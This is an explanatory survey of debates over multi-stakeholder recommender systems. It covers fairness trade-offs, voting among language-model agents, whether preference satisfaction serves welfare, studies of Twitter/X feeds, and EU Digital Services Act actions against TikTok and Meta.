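In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) listed finding ways for stakeholders to resolve trade-offs as one of the field's open problems. Their group included employees of Spotify and Meta, so those companies did not have a ready answer either.

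Engineers usually start by choosing a measure of fairness. In 2022, Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers who built recommenders at seven big technology companies, though practice may have changed since. All of them spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. In a typical project, they wrote more than five new measures of their own. Some had thousands of groups of users, too many to check one by one. They often prioritized one group over another, but one engineer said there was no compelling standard procedure for deciding when to do this.

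The engineers found their companies' lawyers much easier to deal with than the fairness teams. The lawyers came in at the start, and when they ruled out a use of data, the engineers accepted the decision. The fairness teams usually arrived after the system was running with real users, and most of the engineers could choose whether to follow their advice. Eleven volunteers cannot represent the whole industry, but their accounts suggest that legal rights limit what engineers build, while engineers weigh fairness beyond what the law requires against their other work.

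Another approach comes from social choice theory, the study of rules that turn individual preferences into a group decision. Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Agents*, propose to represent each stakeholder by at least one software agent, usually built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Each agent ranks the available items according to its stakeholder's goals, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Suppose three agents rank four songs (an invented example):

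| Agent | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Listeners** | A | B | C | D |
| **Platform** | A | B | C | D |
| **Artists** | B | C | D | A |

Forster and colleagues consider both the Borda and Copeland rules. The Borda rule gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. It favours a song that everyone ranks fairly high, so song B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A. The Copeland rule compares the songs in pairs, so a majority can choose a song that the artists' agent puts last. Under this rule A wins, because two of the three agents prefer it to each of the others.

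Voting avoids having to put a listener's enjoyment and a platform's profit on the same scale. But it doesn't account for how much each party stands to lose, and it gives more influence to a side with more agents. For music, Forster and colleagues suggest separate agents for lyricists, composers and publishers. With equal votes, these three would outvote one agent for listeners and one for the platform. Forster and colleagues also propose measuring each stakeholder's influence on the result, but somebody would still have to decide how much influence is fair.

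Forster and colleagues have not yet tested their framework, but they report other researchers' tests of some of its parts. Aird and colleagues applied voting rules to provider fairness and found that the choice of rule greatly changed the outcome. Uchoa and colleagues, working on education, compared a voting rule with a language model that mediated between the parties. Mediation could favour marginalised groups, whereas voting tended to raise total utility. Their study tested only one voting rule, so it cannot show that voting in general has this effect.

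Someone also has to specify each agent's goals. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand and colleagues argue that the people affected should do this together with the designers. Under full co-production, the most demanding version of their proposal, users and providers would help decide whether to build a recommender at all, what data it should use, and whether the results are good enough to release it. For instance, artists might ask a music service to promote their new songs over their old hits, and they would share in the decision instead of just answering a survey.

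Ekstrand and colleagues expect this to begin with small systems, such as one an artists' collective sets up to help clients find its members' work. They acknowledge that researchers still have to develop many of the methods. Ordinary participants may also struggle to judge fairness, because nobody can tell from a single list of songs whether musicians get equal chances across millions of lists.

Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that participants who disagree could settle on an order of priority among their goals. That may work in a collective whose members know each other. On a service with hundreds of millions of listeners, the organisers would first have to decide how many seats to give listeners, musicians and the company. A musician who lost the vote could still say that the result violated her rights.

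## Whether satisfying preferences serves people, and what oversight follows

A designer who adds up utilities or counts votes must know what each party wants and assume that getting it is good for them. Milano and colleagues trace this assumption to neoclassical welfare economics, and their main finding is that multi-stakeholder recommenders depend on it. User-centred recommenders do too, so the finding favours neither side of the dispute.

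### From clicks to welfare

The economic argument starts from revealed preference. If a person picks x when she could have had y, she reveals that she prefers x to y. As long as her choices are consistent, an economist can describe them with a utility function u, where u(x) > u(y) whenever she prefers x to y. This function only summarises her behaviour. Treating it as a measure of welfare requires the further assumption that she is better off with x because she prefers it. Milano and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who writes that most economists equate welfare with the satisfaction of preferences.

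Recommenders rely on the same reasoning with weaker evidence. If someone watches a cookery video to the end, the system infers an interest in cookery and counts the next cookery video as a success if she watches that too. But she chose from the few videos the system showed her. Milano and colleagues doubt that a system can discover a user's "true utility" from choices among options it selected. On a shared account, the inferred preferences may not belong to any one person.

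### Dirty preferences and framing

Economists and philosophers call preferences "dirty" when they rest on error, incoherence or framing, so satisfying them may not benefit the person. Milano and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps choosing sugary snacks over fruit. Recommending more snacks satisfies the preference she has shown but may damage her health, which they say she also cares about "or ought to".

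If she does care about her health, the recommender has satisfied one of her preferences and frustrated another, and a better model of her preferences could correct this. If she doesn't care but ought to, then some things are good for her whether she wants them or not, and preference satisfaction is the wrong measure of welfare. Milano and colleagues do not supply the different theory of welfare this would require.

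They add that a snack recommendation can harm even a user who declines it, because she has to resist the temptation. The system would record only that she didn't click.

Preferences also depend on how the options are presented. A child may eat a vegetable served one way and refuse it served another. Milano and colleagues think the success of a recommendation likewise depends on how appealing it looks, how the system explains it and how much the user trusts the system.

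One response is nudging, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made popular. A nudge arranges the options, such as by listing fruit first in a snack shop, so that people tend to pick what they would prefer if they had the facts right. Philosophers call these corrected preferences "laundered". Critics find nudging paternalistic, and they doubt that everyone has a consistent set of true underlying preferences. Even with all the facts, someone who wants both cake and a healthy diet may have no settled view about how much of one to give up for the other.

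Hausman has suggested identifying laundered preferences by comparing a person's choices under several framings and considering what she knows and how well she reasons. Milano and colleagues say that these conditions are much harder to meet for recommenders. This seems only partly right, because platforms constantly test different framings on their users. Suppose 40% of viewers click on a film when its picture shows a famous actor and 25% when it shows only the title. The platform then knows that the picture changed the choices of at least 15 viewers in every 100, but not whether those viewers really wanted to see the film.

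### When the system shapes the preference

A recommender can also change the tastes it is trying to predict. In an invented example, a listener wants jazz 55% of the time and folk 45%. Her music service recommends only the genre she wants more often, and each month her taste moves a tenth of the remaining way towards it. If p(t) is the share of the time she wants jazz in month t, then:

p(t + 1) = p(t) + 0.1 × (1 − p(t))

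After ten months p is 1 − 0.45 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.84. The service's recommendations now suit her 84% of the time instead of 55%, although it has learned nothing new about her. If she had started at 45% jazz, the same service would have given her only folk, and she would have ended at about 16% jazz. Measured accuracy would improve equally in both cases.

Milano and colleagues see a dilemma in systems that shape preferences. Such a system could promote preferences that are bad for the user or for society. But if the user now genuinely holds them, satisfying them is still in her interest on the view that welfare is preference satisfaction. That view gives no reason to think the service treated the jazz listener better or worse than the folk listener.

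Changing someone's taste is not always wrong, since good music teachers do it, so the critic needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders affect people's capacity to be their authentic selves. Authenticity could be the test the critic needs, which preference satisfaction cannot provide, but it would be hard to measure from clicks.

An experimenter can partly avoid the problem by asking people what they want before a recommender influences them. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, did this and then gave subjects choices filtered by personalised algorithms. When the algorithm served only their utility, subjects chose options with higher expected value. A platform can rarely ask this early, because it and its competitors have already influenced its users' tastes.

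### What feeds show and what people say they want

Researchers can test part of this by asking users about the posts a feed selects. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

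Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left users feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

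Asking people what they want only partly solves the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by her own answers, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards her own side. Hostility towards her opponents stayed about the same. This suggests that stated preferences can be objectionable too, although a larger pool of tweets might have contained more civil ones from opponents.

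In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared feeds on X with people's values. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each user followed and from the "For You" feed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed, such as tradition, caring or protecting nature. The researchers then calculated rank correlations between the values in each feed and the user's own values, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

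| | Average correlation with users' stated values |
|---|---|
| **Posts from accounts they followed** | 0.302 |
| **Values the feed promoted, all users** | −0.150 |
| **Values the feed promoted, Democrats** | −0.229 |
| **Values the feed promoted, Republicans** | −0.041 |

The result for Democrats is firmer than the one for Republicans, whose correlation was slightly positive (0.037) when Epstein and colleagues repeated the study.

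The researchers suspect that replies are partly to blame. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values. According to documentation that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a 1% chance of an angry reply adds 2.7 times as much to a post's score as a 10% chance of a like. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the data on personal engagement came from only 149 people and the researchers did not test what caused the mismatch.

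Both studies cast doubt on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Someone who chooses to reply angrily to a post is hardly asking for more like it. Neither study shows whether people would be better off with the posts they say they want, and someone who values kindness may still enjoy an argument.

### Audit, monitoring and explanation

Milano and colleagues leave most of these problems to further research, but make some proposals about dirty preferences and framing. They argue that large platforms cannot do without recommenders, because users would otherwise face far too many options, and that any way of presenting options frames them somehow. They therefore think it would be a mistake to oppose all nudging. They want careful audits of framing effects, continuous monitoring of the preferences that systems infer, and explanations that help people use a recommender for their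 own ends.

This advice is sensible, but it addresses the problem's effects without answering the objection. Even if platforms need to filter their catalogues, they don't have to filter by engagement. An auditor comparing two framings also needs a reason to call one better. She can identify clear cases, such as a feed that most users say they regret using, but she has much less basis for judging when a user is well informed about sugar and still keeps choosing the snacks.

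Milano and colleagues propose explanation as a remedy, but they also note that the way a system explains a recommendation can influence a user's preferences. A line such as "because you enjoyed this film" may help the user understand the system, or it may just make the next film more attractive.

Khosrowi and Beck are less willing to build on the existing foundations. In *Like It or Not* (2026), they argue that researchers justify recommenders by their benefits to users but have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. They say the field relies on outdated economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted, and they call for an interdisciplinary research programme to correct this.

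Milano and colleagues identify much the same foundations, yet conclude that the multi-stakeholder approach can make sense of recommenders' social effects. If Khosrowi and Beck are right, that conclusion is premature. Including more stakeholders does not help a designer who cannot measure even one stakeholder's welfare, and it may make things worse if a platform's revenue is much easier to measure than its users' welfare.

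A company could avoid this dispute by claiming only to respect users' choices, and leaving their welfare to them. The defence has some force, because adults are entitled to make choices that are bad for them, such as eating too many snacks. But it works only if the choices are the users' own, and feedback loops cast doubt on that.

### Leaving it to the user

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested something close to the idea that people could use a recommender as a tool. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of brief videos, let people describe what they wanted more of or wanted to avoid. It then simulated viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm, and added or removed videos directly. Fifteen people took part for ten days. One group got prompts while they watched, such as a suggestion to avoid video games after disliking a clip about them. The other group had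 to update their preferences and start the adjustments themselves.

With the prompts, people wanted to see 49.3% of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20.3% without them. The prompted group refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times, and the others 0.14 times. The trial was small, but it suggests that giving people control achieves little if they have to remember to use it. The prompts are also nudges, though they leave it to people to say what they want.

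Even an attentive user sees only her own feed. Milano, with Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Christopher Russell, examined this problem in targeted advertising in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (2021). When a newspaper prints a misleading advertisement, all its readers can see it, so one who spots the problem can complain on behalf of the rest. Online, to take an invented example, an advertisement for an expensive loan might reach only people in debt, who may not recognise the danger, and never be seen by those who would.

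Milano, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose a "civic model" of governance because they think neither greater consumer awareness nor more monitoring by platforms or regulators solves this. They argue that even a sophisticated consumer is vulnerable in isolation, and that platforms and regulators lack much of the contextual knowledge needed to recognise harm. The four authors' argument concerns advertising, but it seems to apply to recommendations too, and it weakens the earlier article's proposals. For example, a woman who reads why the system showed her a job does not learn that it showed better-paid jobs to men.

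Public broadcasters may have an advantage here because their purpose isn't only to give audiences what they choose. The BBC's mission, for example, is to inform, educate and entertain. A broadcaster can therefore recommend a documentary that few viewers would have picked without claiming that they really preferred it. But it still has to decide what counts as public value, and viewers can reasonably disagree. Milano co-wrote a 2022 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, on how the BBC and other public broadcasters use recommenders. It recommended that they define public service value for the digital age, and called for more transparency and public participation.

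### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires some of the same things that Milano and colleagues proposed. Its main duties on recommenders are:

- **Transparency (Article 27):** platforms, apart from small ones, must set out the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, along with any options for changing them.
- **Risk (Articles 34 and 35):** very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess the systemic risks of their services, including their recommenders, and take measures to reduce them.
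- **Audit (Article 37):** very large platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year.
- **A non-profiling option (Article 38):** very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user.

The non-profiling option lets people avoid a feed based on the preferences that a system infers about them. Their feed is still framed, since showing the latest posts favours whoever posts most often. Judging by the Twitter study, they might get political posts they like better but a slightly worse feed overall. People also have to choose the option, and many may never do so unless prompted.

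The law also gives people some means of jointly checking what platforms show each of them. Very large platforms must keep a public archive of their advertisements, and approved researchers can ask for data to study systemic risks. No similar public archive exists for recommended posts.

The European Commission, which enforces these rules on very large platforms, has recently objected to a feedback loop in TikTok's recommendations: the more people interact with one type of video, the more TikTok recommends similar ones (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, 6 November 2026). The Commission considers this harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Its preliminary view is that TikTok neither assessed these risks adequately nor took effective measures against them, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can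 the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*.

The Commission can treat damage to a lonely teenager's mental health as a harm whether or not she truly prefers videos about loneliness, which avoids the hardest part of the dispute about preferences. This approach works best for serious harms that most people recognise, and gives less guidance about a feed that merely narrows someone's taste in music.

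The case followed a preliminary finding in February about TikTok's addictive design, including its endless scroll and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok called it "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendation algorithms among the features at issue.

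None of these findings is final. Under the procedure described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a December announcement about scam advertisements, the company can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, that could be about $11 billion if it reached the $186 billion turnover it reportedly hoped for in 2025. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the November finding was the fifth against TikTok, and the company had not yet faced far-reaching consequences.
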